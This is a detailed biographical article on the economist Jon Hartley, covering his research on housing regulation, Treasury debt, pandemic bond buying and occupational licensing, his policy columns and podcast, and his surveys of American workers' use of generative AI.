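# Jon Hartley: economist, Hoover Institution fellow and podcast host

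## Education, finance jobs and early research, 2009–2021

Jon Hartley, who publishes as Jonathan S. Hartley, is a Canadian-American economist who works on finance, macroeconomics and labor economics. According to his ProMarket contributor page, he has a doctorate from Stanford University and is an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. He also hosts an economics podcast for Hoover.

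Most of his research concerns government debt, central banks, housing and the regulation of work, and he began studying artificial intelligence later. Since December 2024 he and three co-authors have surveyed American workers about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produces text, images or code on request. Those surveys are why a finance and macroeconomics researcher appears in debates about AI and jobs. The UT Austin School of Civic Leadership's page *Jon Hartley* also lists him as a cofounder of GenerativeAI Research. He had worked with survey data before, in one of his first substantial papers, which used a questionnaire that nearly 2,500 American communities had answered about their building rules.

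### Chicago, Goldman Sachs and Harvard

Hartley studied economics and mathematics at the University of Chicago. From 2009 to 2010 he was a research assistant at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, a regional arm of the US central bank (the Fed), according to *Jon Hartley*, his profile at the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank that made him a fellow. The earliest paper in *Jonathan Hartley*, his entry in the economics publication index IDEAS/RePEc, dates from that job. The paper, which he wrote with Maude Toussaint-Comeau, is about the savings of working-age households with and without health insurance.

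Hartley was at the Chicago Fed just after the 2008 financial crisis, and years afterwards he told FREOPP that the Fed's response to the Great Recession had "a profound effect on my thinking". He described regulating banks, setting interest rates and lending when nobody else will as remarkably powerful tools for helping people hurt by a recession. He did not say which of the Fed's measures worked, or how well. His later research on bond buying used data to examine that question.

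Hartley worked at Goldman Sachs Asset Management from 2011 to 2019, with a couple of years out for an MBA at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. He started as a quantitative analyst dealing with clients' portfolios and later became an associate in fixed income (bonds), working on portfolio construction and risk. According to Financial Sense, he also co-founded JobStats and Real Time Macroeconomics, which built real-time labor-market indicators from data scraped from the web. *Jon Hartley WG17*, Wharton Magazine's profile of him at 27, mentions Real Time Macroeconomics alongside his Goldman job. In 2016 he and Kevin Hassett used prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to estimate how electable that year's presidential candidates were. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published the paper.

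After Goldman, he earned a master's degree in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. His Bruegel profile from that period lists stints at the New York Fed, the World Bank and the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. At the committee, he worked under Scott Winship on regulations that raise the cost of living. He told FREOPP that the job let him see how monetary policy, taxes and zoning affect poverty. He also did an analytics internship with the Dallas Cowboys football team.

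Alongside these jobs, Hartley wrote about economics for the general press. The Hoover Institution lists Forbes and The Huffington Post among the outlets he contributed to regularly, and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, describes him as a former economics columnist for both.

### Measuring how hard it is to build

Hartley's three main papers from before Stanford first came out as working papers, which researchers circulate before journal publication and may still revise. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organization through which many American economists release their work, issued them in 2019 and 2020.

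The first is about housing. Economists had long suspected that local rules on what may be built, and who must approve it, help explain high house prices in coastal cities. Testing this requires a measure of how strict each place is, and strictness takes many forms. A town can cap building permits, require large lots, charge fees, or take a year to decide on an application. To measure strictness, Gyourko, Hartley and Krimmel (2021), in *The local residential land use regulatory environment across U.S. housing markets*, repeated a survey that Wharton researchers had first run in 2006. They obtained complete data for 2,472 communities, most of them suburbs.

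They built twelve sub-indexes from the answers. One scores density rules from 0, if a community has no minimum lot size anywhere, to 4, if its largest minimum is above two acres. Another counts the bodies that must approve a project even when it breaks no zoning rule, with one point for each body that decides by simple majority and two for each that needs a supermajority. A third averages the months that different kinds of applications take. They then combined the twelve using factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what the scores have in common, and rescaled the result to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Higher scores mean stricter regulation.

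The index gives weights of 0.40 to 0.42 to the involvement of courts, state legislatures and local political groups, but 0.09 to density restrictions and 0.12 to caps on supply. Density restrictions get a low weight because nearly every community has a minimum lot size, so that rule does little to distinguish one place from another. Gyourko and colleagues note that the weights show what drives a community's rank, and that a rule with a small weight can still restrict construction a lot. A score is therefore safer to use as a ranking than as a measure of how much housing the rules prevent.

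To show what the scores meant in practice, they compared the least regulated quarter and the most regulated quarter of communities in metropolitan areas with the middle half.

| | Least regulated quarter | Middle half | Most regulated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a decision | 3.7 months | 5.0 months | 8.4 months |
| Share charging builders impact or infrastructure fees | 20% | 56% | 75% |
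| Share requiring affordable housing | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| Median house value, 2010 | $172,576 | $215,782 | $304,262 |

Even among the lightly regulated places, 94 percent set a minimum lot size somewhere, and two separate bodies typically have to approve a project that needs rezoning. Among the 44 metropolitan areas with at least ten responses, San Francisco and New York were the strictest, each more than one standard deviation above the national average. Cleveland, Detroit and St. Louis were among the lightest of the larger markets. Differences between metropolitan areas account for only 45 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between neighboring towns account for the rest.

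The 890 communities that answered in both 2006 and 2018 showed almost no loosening of regulation. No metropolitan market that was highly regulated in 2006 had become even modestly less regulated by 2018. Within the strict markets, the share of strict towns had grown, which leaves a middle-class family in the San Francisco Bay Area with fewer less strict towns to move to.

These findings do not establish whether regulation makes houses expensive. The correlation between a community's score and its earlier house values is 0.28, but causation could run either way, since rich towns may choose strict rules. The paper contributes a measure that other researchers can use to study the causal question.

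### What floating-rate notes cost the Treasury

The second paper was closer to Hartley's day job in bonds. In January 2014 the US Treasury began selling two-year floating-rate notes. Their interest moves with short-term market rates, as UCLA Anderson Review's *A ‘Safer’ Treasury Bond* explains, while an ordinary Treasury note pays a fixed rate until it matures. The Treasury hoped to rely less on short-term bills, which it must keep refinancing, and it also said it wanted to borrow at the lowest cost over time. In *Should the U.S. Government Issue Floating Rate Notes?*, Hartley and Jermann (2020) checked whether the notes had met that cost goal.

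A floating-rate note pays the going rate on three-month Treasury bills plus a fixed margin, the spread, which investors set by bidding at auction. Hartley and Urban Jermann, a finance professor at Wharton, worked out what the spread should have been if the notes were priced consistently with all other Treasury debt on the same day. They solved for the spread θ that makes a new note worth exactly its face value:

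1 = Σ (fᵢ + θ/4) / (1 + rᵢ) + 1 / (1 + r₈), summed over the eight quarterly payments i = 1 to 8

Here fᵢ is the average bill rate that the day's yields imply for quarter i, and rᵢ is the total interest on money lent from the auction until that quarter's payment. For a plain floating-rate note, θ would be zero. The Treasury's differs because each payment reflects the average of the weekly bill rates over the quarter rather than the rate at its start. When markets expect rates to rise, averaging makes the note a little more valuable, so the fair spread is slightly negative. On April 29, 2015, implied rates were climbing by about 16 basis points a quarter (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Averaging was worth about half of that, and the exact calculation gives a fair spread of −7.3 basis points.

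The spread was positive at every auction. Between 2014 and 2019, the Treasury paid 5 to 39 basis points a year more than the benchmark implied. In 2017, an average of about $328 billion of the notes was outstanding and the average excess was 21.2 basis points, so the extra cost was roughly $700 million, or 0.15 percent of the government's interest expense that year.

Hartley and Jermann checked their benchmark in two ways. First, they used a fuller pricing model that allows for uncertainty about future rates, which changed the result by well under one basis point. Second, they compared the notes with a strategy of buying bills and reinvesting the proceeds as each matured. Notes with a larger estimated excess spread went on to earn larger extra returns over the bills, as one would expect if investors had received a bargain. It is harder to say why the bargain lasted. Ahn and Ahn revisited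 the question in 2022 from the perspective of the swap market and still called it a puzzle in their paper's title.

The paper's answer to its title question is more favorable to floating-rate notes than its cost estimate suggests. In the second half, the authors model a government that wants to keep taxes steady. Bills are cheap to issue because investors value them almost as money, but a government that relies on them risks having to refinance at higher rates. In the model, floating-rate notes can hedge that risk, and issuing some can be optimal if the government is issuing relatively few bills. The case for the notes is therefore conditional and rests on a deliberately simplified model, whereas the estimate of their extra cost comes from auction prices.

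### Central banks' bond buying in the pandemic

The third paper was about the kind of crisis response that had impressed Hartley at the Chicago Fed. Central banks normally steer the economy through a short-term interest rate. When that rate nears zero, they have little room to cut it further, so during the Great Recession several bought long-term bonds on a huge scale, a policy called quantitative easing. Heavy buying raises a bond's price. Because the bond's payments are fixed, a higher price lowers its yield, the return a new buyer earns, and long-term borrowing gets cheaper across the economy. Until 2020, it was mostly rich countries that used this policy. In March and April of that year, as COVID-19 disrupted markets, central banks in countries such as Colombia and Indonesia tried it too.

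Rebucci, Hartley and Jiménez (2020), in *An Event Study of COVID-19 Central Bank Quantitative Easing*, estimated how 30 announcements by 21 central banks affected the yield on each country's 10-year government bonds. An event study measures an event's effect by comparing outcomes, such as bond yields, just before and just after it. They compared yield changes over one, two and three days with the size of ordinary moves since January 2017. The method works only if the news is a surprise, nothing else important happens in the window, and the market absorbs the news quickly.

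In advanced economies, the average announcement lowered the yield by 0.13 percentage points on the day and 0.10 points over three days. In emerging markets, it lowered the yield by 0.23 points on the day and 0.42 points over three days. The authors conclude that bond buying had not become less effective since the Great Recession and that it had a much stronger effect in emerging markets.

The individual results are a reason for some caution about the second claim. Romania's yield fell by 1.50 points in a day, and without Romania the emerging-market average drops to about 0.16, close to the advanced-economy figure. Three announcements, by Colombia, Romania and Turkey, make up most of the three-day effect. Yields rose in Sweden, and elsewhere the fall did not always last. The US 10-year yield fell by 0.21 points on March 16, the first trading day after the Fed's opening announcement, but by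 the end of the three-day window it was 0.24 points higher than before.

Only Croatia's central bank, of those in the sample, acted before the Fed, so a fall in Polish or South African yields may have owed more to the Fed than to those countries' own central banks. Rebucci and colleagues raise this problem and address it with a second method, a statistical model of many linked economies that can hold world interest rates and spillovers from other countries constant. In that model, a change in one country's long-term rates still affects its own output and exchange rate. But the data are quarterly and end before the pandemic, so they offer evidence of how such changes usually work, not of which central bank's announcement moved yields in March 2020.

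The paper changed a good deal while it was a working paper. Hartley and Rebucci (2020) wrote the first version, dated June 2020, without Daniel Jiménez. It covered 24 announcements. In the abstract, which the Japanese blog himaginary (2020) reproduced, they reported an average one-day fall of 0.14 points in developed markets and described the effect as slightly smaller than in the Great Recession. Two years later the estimate was almost the same, but the authors saw no loss of effectiveness.

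In a column that Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, dates to July 6, 2020, Hartley and four co-authors, including Rebucci, argued that emerging-market central banks could buy their own governments' bonds to support spending on health, welfare and economic stimulus. They limited this advice to credible central banks in countries with flexible exchange rates and firmly anchored inflation expectations, in response to the usual fear that investors will take the purchases for money-printing and flee, sinking the currency and setting off inflation.

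The event study gives the argument about the currency some support, since emerging-market currencies lost an average of only 0.08 percent against the dollar over three days, less than those of advanced economies. Toraman's later event study of the pandemic programs, *Asset purchase programmes and the exchange rate* (2026), also suggests that such purchases might help emerging markets steady their exchange rates in times of distress, without necessarily trading in the currency market. But a three-day window cannot detect inflation, which builds over months and years.

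## Stanford, the Hoover Institution and the podcast, 2021–2026

Hartley began a doctorate in economics at Stanford in 2021 and soon started working at the Hoover Institution. A Macdonald-Laurier Institute profile from 2023 lists him as a research assistant to John Cochrane, a Hoover senior fellow who works on asset prices and inflation. In 2024 Hoover called him a research associate, and by mid-2025 he was signing columns as a policy fellow.

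His profiles list different current positions, mainly because some are older than others. Hoover's undated profile lists him as a policy fellow. The UT Austin School of Civic Leadership describes him as an incoming assistant professor and a doctoral candidate, and a Hoover working paper from April 2026 also lists him as a candidate. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis gave his affiliation as UT Austin and Hoover. ProMarket's description appears to be the newest, since it accompanies an article about his 2026 research on occupational licensing. It describes him as a visiting fellow at Hoover who has finished his doctorate. He seems to have completed the degree and moved to Texas around the middle of 2026.

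He continued to pursue his earlier interests during his doctorate. In 2024, the *Journal of Financial Economics* published his work with Urban Jermann on floating-rate notes. IDEAS/RePEc also lists a 2024 Bank of Canada note on mortgage stress tests, written with Nuno Paixão, and an experimental paper on insurance for college students.

### How the Treasury's mix of debt affects yields

In *Does Government Debt Management Matter?* (2026), Hartley and Lorenzo Rigon of the investment firm Two Sigma ask whether the US Treasury's choice between short-term and long-term borrowing changes the yields it pays. This was Hartley's job market paper, the main piece of research that economists finishing a doctorate submit when applying for academic posts.

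In a benchmark that Robert Barro set out in 1974, the choice between short-term and long-term government debt makes no difference. A government that borrows differently today will tax differently later, and households that foresee this adjust their savings to cancel the effect. In Hartley and Rigon's model, the choice matters. Someone who buys a ten-year bond but needs the money sooner must sell it at a price nobody can know in advance. If investors cannot insure against that risk, they want a higher yield, and the more long-term debt the government sells, the more of the risk they bear.

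This is difficult to test with ordinary historical data because the Treasury has tended to shift toward short-term bills in recessions, when interest rates also fall. Yields and the debt mix therefore move together for reasons unrelated to investors' demand for bonds. Hartley and Rigon get around the problem by using the quarterly refunding announcement. The Treasury first publishes the total it needs to borrow. Two days later, usually at 8:30 on a Wednesday morning, it announces how much it plans to sell at each maturity over the next three months. Investors already know the total by then, so the new information is about the mix.

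Prices should respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. To measure it, Hartley and Rigon collected J.P. Morgan's published forecasts, which go back to the mid-1990s, and subtracted them from what the Treasury announced. They weighted each surprise by the bond's duration, a measure of how strongly its price responds to interest rates, because a billion dollars of 30-year bonds carries more interest-rate risk than a billion of 10-year notes. They expressed the total in ten-year equivalents.

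On November 1, 2023, for example, the Treasury announced $3 billion less than dealers expected at each of three maturities: 10, 20 and 30 years. The durations were 8.7, 13.35 and 18, so the surprise in billions of dollars was

−3 × (8.7 + 13.35 + 18) / 8.7 = −13.8

or about −0.05 percent of GDP.

To measure the market's response, they compared the average yield in the ten minutes before each announcement with the average from ten to twenty minutes after it. Over a day or a month, yields also react to economic data, speeches and the Federal Reserve. Within half an hour, little else affects them except GDP figures, which are occasionally released at the same moment, and adjusting for those barely changed the results. Hartley's study of pandemic bond buying had used much longer windows and had not measured how large each surprise was.

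Across 72 announcements, a surprise worth 1 percent of GDP in ten-year equivalents raised the 10-year yield by 8.2 basis points but barely moved the 3-month yield, widening the gap between them by 7.5 basis points. Another 2026 working paper, *Treasury Supply Shocks*, uses futures prices around auction announcements and also finds that unexpected increases in debt raise yields.

The size of the effect is less certain. Hartley and Rigon estimate an effect on the gap of 7 to 20 basis points and conclude that it is larger than the roughly 6 found in earlier research. But their main estimate of 7.5 has a standard error of 2.3, so it is statistically compatible with 6. A higher estimate of 15 basis points comes from just 22 announcements for which Bloomberg had surveyed several dealers.

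They also say their figures may be too high because the Treasury seldom changes course. Investors therefore treat a three-month plan as a guide to later borrowing too, which makes the true surprise bigger than the measured one. In November 2023, for example, the main estimate implied that a surprise of 0.05 percent of GDP would lower the 10-year yield by less than half a basis point, but long-term yields fell by about 5 basis points. Most announcements moved yields by less than one.

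The size of the effect matters for the paper's policy advice. Hartley and Rigon put their results into a model that a committee of market participants uses to advise the Treasury. The model weighs average interest costs against how much those costs vary from year to year. When they raise the assumed effect from 6 to 12 basis points, the best mix of debt in the model includes more short-term bills. An effect of 7 or 8 basis points would make a weaker case for changing the mix.

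They also find that surprises in 3-year notes move the 10-year yield while surprises in 30-year bonds do not, and they take this as evidence that different investors favor different maturities. However, the effect of 3-year notes is no longer statistically significant when they leave out one announcement from late 2008.

### Management and occupational licensing

Hartley's other line of research is on growth and regulation. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Sadun, Schuh et al., 2025), which he wrote with a team that includes Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, models better management as both raising a firm's productivity and lowering its costs of buying, selling, opening and closing plants. The model is fitted to US Census data. In it, mergers tend to move plants into the hands of better managers, and a simulated complete ban on mergers and acquisitions lowers GDP by about 15 percent. That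 estimate does not show whether regulators should allow a particular merger. The paper also attributes about 20 percent of the productivity differences between the United States and other countries to management practices.

In the 1950s, about one in twenty American workers held a job that legally required a government license. By the early 2000s, about one in four did, but there was little comparable information for other countries. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) compiled survey estimates for 44 countries, some from their own new surveys. Denmark has the lowest share of licensed workers, about 14 percent, while the share is above 40 percent in India and South Africa. People with a license earn between 6 and 19 percent more than similar workers without one. Countries with more licensing tend to have lower output per person, larger informal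 sectors and worse scores for the quality of government.

In *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the writer argues that the Indian figure of 42 percent is too high and questions how the study counts people. Workers count as licensed if they say that they hold a license and that their job requires one. Hartley and Kleiner assume that workers who say their job requires a license but that they have none are confused, and drop them. That is sensible where few people work illegally, but in India many do, and including them would push the figure even higher. Indian respondents may also be describing what happens in practice rather than what the law requires. The study's main finding rests on comparing poor countries with rich ones, so it could be distorted if people in the two groups tend to understand the questions differently. The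 writer does accept the low figures for Denmark, Sweden and France, which other surveys confirm, and takes them as a sign that licensing often protects incumbents rather than consumers.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hartley and Kleiner call the cross-country relationships "descriptive rather than causal". Hartley goes further in a FREOPP column, *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth*. He argues that the time, money and exams needed for a license fall hardest on poor people, and wants reform near the top of the political agenda. There is a plausible mechanism by which licensing could hurt the poor, but the cross-country data cannot support the claim that it holds back growth, since weak government could produce both heavy licensing and low incomes.

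### The columns: growth through supply

In his columns from these years, Hartley mostly argues that rich countries should grow by making it easier to produce things, rather than by stimulating spending. He and Cochrane made the general case in *Time for Supply*, which Project Syndicate published on March 3, 2022. US output per person had grown 2.3 percent a year from the end of World War II to 2000, but only 1.4 percent a year since. Some economists blamed the slowdown on weak demand, which governments could cure by spending more or cutting interest rates. Cochrane and Hartley argue that the return of inflation disproved this explanation, because it showed that the economy could not produce enough to meet existing demand.

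Their remedies include looser zoning, fewer licensing rules, lower tariffs, more economic immigration and more school choice. They would also redesign welfare programs so that people lose no more than about 50 cents of benefits for each extra dollar they earn. They concede that this is "terrible politics", since some group gains from each rule, but they find some hope in progressives who had begun to campaign against housing restrictions. Their inference from inflation is weaker than they make it sound, because high inflation in 2022 is good evidence that demand was outrunning supply that year but does not establish what had held growth back in the decade before.

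In September 2022 the new British prime minister, Liz Truss, announced tax cuts and a large energy subsidy. British government bond prices plunged, and she was out of office within weeks. In *The Liz Truss Tragedy* (2022), Cochrane and Hartley argue that Truss was right about the problem, since British output per person was lower than in 2007, but that she failed on execution. They call the £60 billion subsidy an obvious first mistake. They also fault the government for selling its tax cuts as money in people's pockets, an argument for stimulus during inflation, instead of explaining how lower tax rates encourage work and investment. They would have started with housing and energy rules, where voters can see the problem for themselves. They dismiss the bond-market trouble as "hiccups" caused largely by the Bank of England's interest-rate rises and badly regulated pension funds.

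A reader of Cochrane's blog questioned the diagnosis, noting that Britain was already lightly regulated compared with the United States and the big European economies and had still not outgrown France. Truss defended her record a year later at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, but did not persuade the institute's Hannah White, Gemma Tetlow and Tom Pope. In 2022 the institute had warned about her neglect of institutions, parliamentary scrutiny and evidence, which implies that selling her policies better would not have been enough.

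The third argument is narrower and rests on Hartley's own research. A company that buys a machine normally deducts the cost from its taxable profit over several years. Full expensing lets it deduct everything at once, which is worth more because the tax saving arrives sooner. The 2017 US tax law allowed this for equipment, but only temporarily. In 2025, while the Senate was considering a new tax bill, Hartley and Joshua Rauh, a finance professor at Stanford, wrote *How to Get More Growth from the Republican Tax Bill*, which urged Congress to make full expensing permanent and extend it to buildings. They argued that a firm planning a factory should not have to guess whether the tax break will still exist when it spends the money.

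Their evidence came from a study with Kevin Hassett, who by then directed the White House's National Economic Council and so worked for the administration promoting the bill. Using the 2017 law as a natural experiment, they found that cutting the cost of capital by one percentage point raised investment by about three points, according to Hartley in *The most pro-growth component of tax reform*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had assumed a much smaller response.

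More investment alone does not deliver the growth that Hartley and Rauh hoped for in their column. They measured the bill against a House target of 2.6 percent annual growth, compared with the CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent. Reaching the target would make the economy about 8 percent larger after ten years than the CBO expected. They cite a Tax Foundation estimate that permanent expensing of buildings would produce a long-run gain of 1.3 percent. They also cite Robert Barro's projection of a 5 percent long-run gain in productivity and wages from the 2017 law, but much of that came from a corporate tax rate cut that was already permanent. They argue that Barro's model understated the response of investment, so the true gain could be larger.

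The final law made full expensing permanent for equipment and research, and temporary for some buildings. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, agreed that expensing was valuable but objected to the law as a whole. It expected the law to add debt worth 50 percent of GDP over 30 years, and argued that the resulting inflation and slower growth would outweigh the benefit of expensing. In his column on the law, Hartley responds to deficit critics in general. He grants that some concerns about other provisions are valid, but calls the cost of expensing itself modest and expects extra investment to recover part of the lost revenue. His defense of expensing is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection to the law as a whole. He and Rauh had earlier said that the bill should cut more spending, and that further cuts would be worth making to get permanent expensing.

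### *Capitalism and Freedom in the Twenty-First Century*

Hartley has interviewed economists and policymakers for his podcast since 2020. He named it after Milton Friedman's 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, and episodes often cover subjects from the book, such as occupational licensing, school vouchers and inflation. Friedman was based at Hoover from the late 1970s until his death in 2006. In July 2024 Hoover's Economic Policy Working Group, which Cochrane chairs with the economist John Taylor, adopted the show as its official podcast.

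In the first episode under the new arrangement, Hartley describes the format as one-on-one conversations about people's careers and main ideas, with more attention to long-term trends than to the day's news. Guests include the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, who announced his retirement on the show. The Mercatus Center lists the Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran and the historian Niall Ferguson among later guests. Cochrane, Rauh, Hassett and Kleiner have been both guests and co-authors of Hartley's.

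Cochrane was the guest for that first Hoover episode and asked many of the questions himself. One was about Hartley's attempt to test the fiscal theory of the price level, which Cochrane has championed. According to the theory, inflation rises when people doubt that the government will raise enough in future to repay its debt. Hartley explained that he could start in 1800, take the budget surpluses that governments actually ran afterwards, discount them to their value at that date, and compare the result with the real value of the debt, then repeat this for later years. The theory had worked better than he expected, though not perfectly. Cochrane pointed out that the test is difficult because nobody knows what surpluses people expected at the time, or what discount rate they used.

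They disagreed more openly about the large mathematical models of the economy that central banks maintain. Hartley told Cochrane, his former boss, that their views probably differed. Drawing on his time in policy institutions, he said that officials rarely change their minds about interest rates because of the models, and that economists would do better to look for cleaner evidence of cause and effect. Cochrane answered that the models might be right and the conventional story wrong. In that story, higher interest rates steadily bring inflation down, but even a three-equation version of the standard model does not produce that result.

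He was gentler with Truss, whom he interviewed in July 2025. In the Hoover Institution (2025) transcript, he begins with her childhood and university years, as his format suggests, and his questions are often long and include his own opinions. He called her 2022 plan a fairly standard growth agenda, financed partly by borrowing. Truss interrupted to reject the point about borrowing, arguing that the planned tax rises would have damaged the economy and made the deficit worse. Hartley did not press the point. He said that the media had portrayed the episode wrongly, and that falling gilt prices had forced pension funds to sell their own gilts, which drove prices down further. This explanation helped her case. Truss agreed, and said that the Bank of England had since attributed two-thirds of the rise in yields to those funds. When Hartley asked about the crisis, he did not mention the energy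 subsidy that he and Cochrane had criticized in 2022.

Hartley came closest to disagreeing when Truss attacked central banks. He began to say that their independence was important, but Truss interrupted to ask what they were independent from, then answered that they were independent from blame and accountability. Hartley moved on to whether central banks should be working on climate change and race.

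## Surveying workers' use of generative AI, from December 2024

Hartley asked about AI on his podcast before he began collecting data on it. He interviewed the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu some time before Acemoglu won a Nobel Prize in October 2024. They mostly discussed whether democracy and good institutions make countries richer, but near the end of the Hoover Institution transcript, Hartley turned to *Power and Progress*, in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that ordinary people have shared in the gains from new technology only after a political struggle. Hartley asked how to make generative AI complement human work rather than substitute for it, and whether governments should already be doing something about it.

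Acemoglu answered with the example of the British textile industry, where weavers' wages fell to about a third of their earlier level when machines took over weaving in the early 19th century. Wages rose later, after newer technology created new tasks for workers and trade unions gave them bargaining power. He expected AI development to focus mostly on automation, because large technology companies make money by selling automation tools or using data for advertising. When Hartley brought up a tax on digital ads, Acemoglu said he supported one and that a federal agency might also be needed to promote AI that helps workers. Hartley did not say whether he agreed with any of this.

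### Who answered, and what they were asked

In December 2024 Hartley began surveying American workers with Filip Jolevski of the World Bank, Vitor Melo, now at the RAND Corporation, and Brendan Moore, now at the University of Michigan. The fullest account of the project is a working paper by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, dated July 21, 2026. By March 2026 the team had completed six rounds with 25,146 respondents in total, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI at work. Funding came from the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, and from Emergent Ventures, a grant program at the Mercatus Center, where Hartley is an affiliated scholar.

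The respondents came from Dynata, a company that recruits people to answer online surveys. Hartley and his co-authors describe their sample as random, but it was drawn from Dynata's panel rather than from all American workers. People who sign up for online surveys may well be more comfortable with software than other workers.

To make the sample resemble the workforce, the authors weighted the answers using the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey for November 2024. They grouped people by age, sex, race and whether they had a bachelor's degree. If a group made up 10 percent of workers but 15 percent of respondents, each of its members would count as two-thirds of a person. This weighting corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, but not for having graduates who are unusually keen on AI.

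After reading a definition of generative AI, workers answer the question "Do you use generative AI for your job?" The adoption rate is the share who answer yes. Only those workers answer the detailed questions, such as how many hours a week they use it and for which of 35 kinds of task. One question, similar to one Hartley had asked Acemoglu, is whether AI did their most recent task for them, helped them do it faster, gave advice or checked the result.

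Several of the questions are identical to ones in an older survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, so the two surveys can be compared directly, although Hartley and his co-authors include workers over 65 and the older survey stops at 64.

### How many workers use it

The first results suggested very fast growth. The 2025 version of the paper put adoption at 30.1 percent in December 2024, 43.2 percent in March and April 2025, and 45.9 percent in June and July, according to a blog post that quotes it, Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* (2025). But at an online event in November 2025, Hartley said that about 37 percent of workers were using generative AI at the end of September, according to the event summary, the Volcker Alliance's *Special Briefing* (2025). He said adoption had surged early in the year and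 then leveled off over the summer.

In the 2026 paper, Hartley and colleagues also revise their earlier estimates. They now put adoption at about 30 percent by the end of March 2025, followed by a plateau in the mid-to-high 30s, and no longer show a peak of 46 percent. With roughly 4,200 people in an average wave, chance alone would move such a figure by only a point or two.

They do not explain the change from 46 percent to 37. The most likely cause is weighting, since the older figures described "survey respondents" and the newer ones describe the workforce. In the December 2024 wave, nearly half of people with graduate degrees used AI at work, as did 37 percent of those whose highest degree was a bachelor's and about 20 percent of those with a high school diploma or some college. At those rates, a sample in which the share of graduates was 20 percentage points too high would overstate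 adoption by about 4 points, so education alone would not easily account for the change. Weighting by age and sex may account for more of it, and a footnote also mentions a real decline in measured use in late 2025. The 2026 paper is not quite consistent about the level, because its comparison of 2025 adoption across countries puts the United States at about 40 percent or more.

Figures from other surveys have kept rising. Bick, Blandin and Deming published their newest figures in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* tracks a stricter measure from the same survey, counting only people who used AI for work in the past week. Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University, has used Gallup polling data to track people who use AI often.

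| Figures from | Who counts as a user | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers 18 and over who use generative AI for their job | About 30% (early 2025) | Mid-to-high 30s (end of 2025) |
| St. Louis Fed | Workers aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for their job | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
| The FRED Blog | The same group, if they used it in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
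| Makridis | Employees who use AI often | 9% (2023) | 26% (2026) |

Much of the spread in the last column comes from differences in what the questions asked. Someone who asked a chatbot for help twice last spring could truthfully say they use generative AI for work, but would not count as a past-week or frequent user.

Wording cannot explain why the results of Hartley's survey and the Bick survey have diverged, however, because the two ask nearly the same question on this point. Their results almost agreed at the end of 2024, but a year later Hartley's figure was 36 percent and Bick's was 41 percent, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). Older workers account for little of that gap. People over 65 are about 7 percent of the US workforce, so even if none of them used AI, including them would lower Bick's figure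 to about 38 percent. The gap more likely comes from differences between the two online panels or in how the two teams weight them.

Hartley and his co-authors treat the plateau as real and point out that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" were falling too. This is weak support, since people who use a tool every day can open the app without searching for its name. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab monitor last updated in November 2026, reports that use at work has fallen in Hartley's survey but is still rising toward 50 percent in the other two it lists, Gallup's and Bick's. It also notes that self-reports can miss AI built into other software. Because use is still rising in both of the other surveys, one of which uses the same question as Hartley's, the plateau probably reflects something about his sample. His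 survey is still decent evidence that at least a third of American workers were using generative AI by the end of 2025.

It has stronger evidence about who those workers are. Adoption was about 20 percent among people earning under $50,000 and nearly 50 percent among those earning over $200,000, and it was higher among men (38 percent) than women (28 percent). Only a third of users turned to AI every weekday, and the median user spent five hours a week with it.

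Hartley's results by occupation also resemble those of the Bick survey. Economists often give each occupation an exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work a language model could speed up, based on task descriptions rather than actual use. In both surveys, occupations with higher scores have higher adoption, with similar slopes of 0.55 in Hartley's data and 0.67 in Bick's. Some exceptions also appear in both surveys. Office and administrative workers in Hartley's survey use AI less than their scores would predict. In the Bick survey, medical secretaries and administrative assistants have an adoption rate of 16.8 percent, against a predicted 61 percent. St. Louis Fed researchers connect such gaps with sensitive records.

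In the appendix to the 2026 paper, supervisors of construction and extraction workers have the highest rate of generative AI use of any occupational group, at 74 percent, ahead of computer occupations at 68 percent. Some of the groups contain few respondents, so this ranking is unreliable.

### How much time it saves

Describing results from the early waves at the November 2025 event, Hartley said that people who use generative AI for a task save about two-thirds of the time it would otherwise take. For example, a report that would take 90 minutes without AI would take about 30 with it.

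Twelve days earlier, the blogger behind Sex, Drugs and Economics had called the data behind this claim "very fishy". The paper had plotted the average time for each kind of task, with and without AI. Almost every task took between 25 and 39 minutes with AI, whether it was writing, persuasion or repairing things, and repairing showed one of the largest savings. The blogger suspected that people were anchoring on 30 minutes, giving a round number that came easily to mind instead of recalling the task. The averages also varied much less with AI. Their standard deviation was 11 percent of their mean, compared with 23 percent without it, though one would expect the two percentages to be about equal.

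Hartley and his co-authors do not appear to have answered this in print. Their 2026 paper moves the charts of time savings to an appendix and leaves them out of its main findings. It also reproduces the questionnaire, which the blogger had not seen, and the wording points to further problems.

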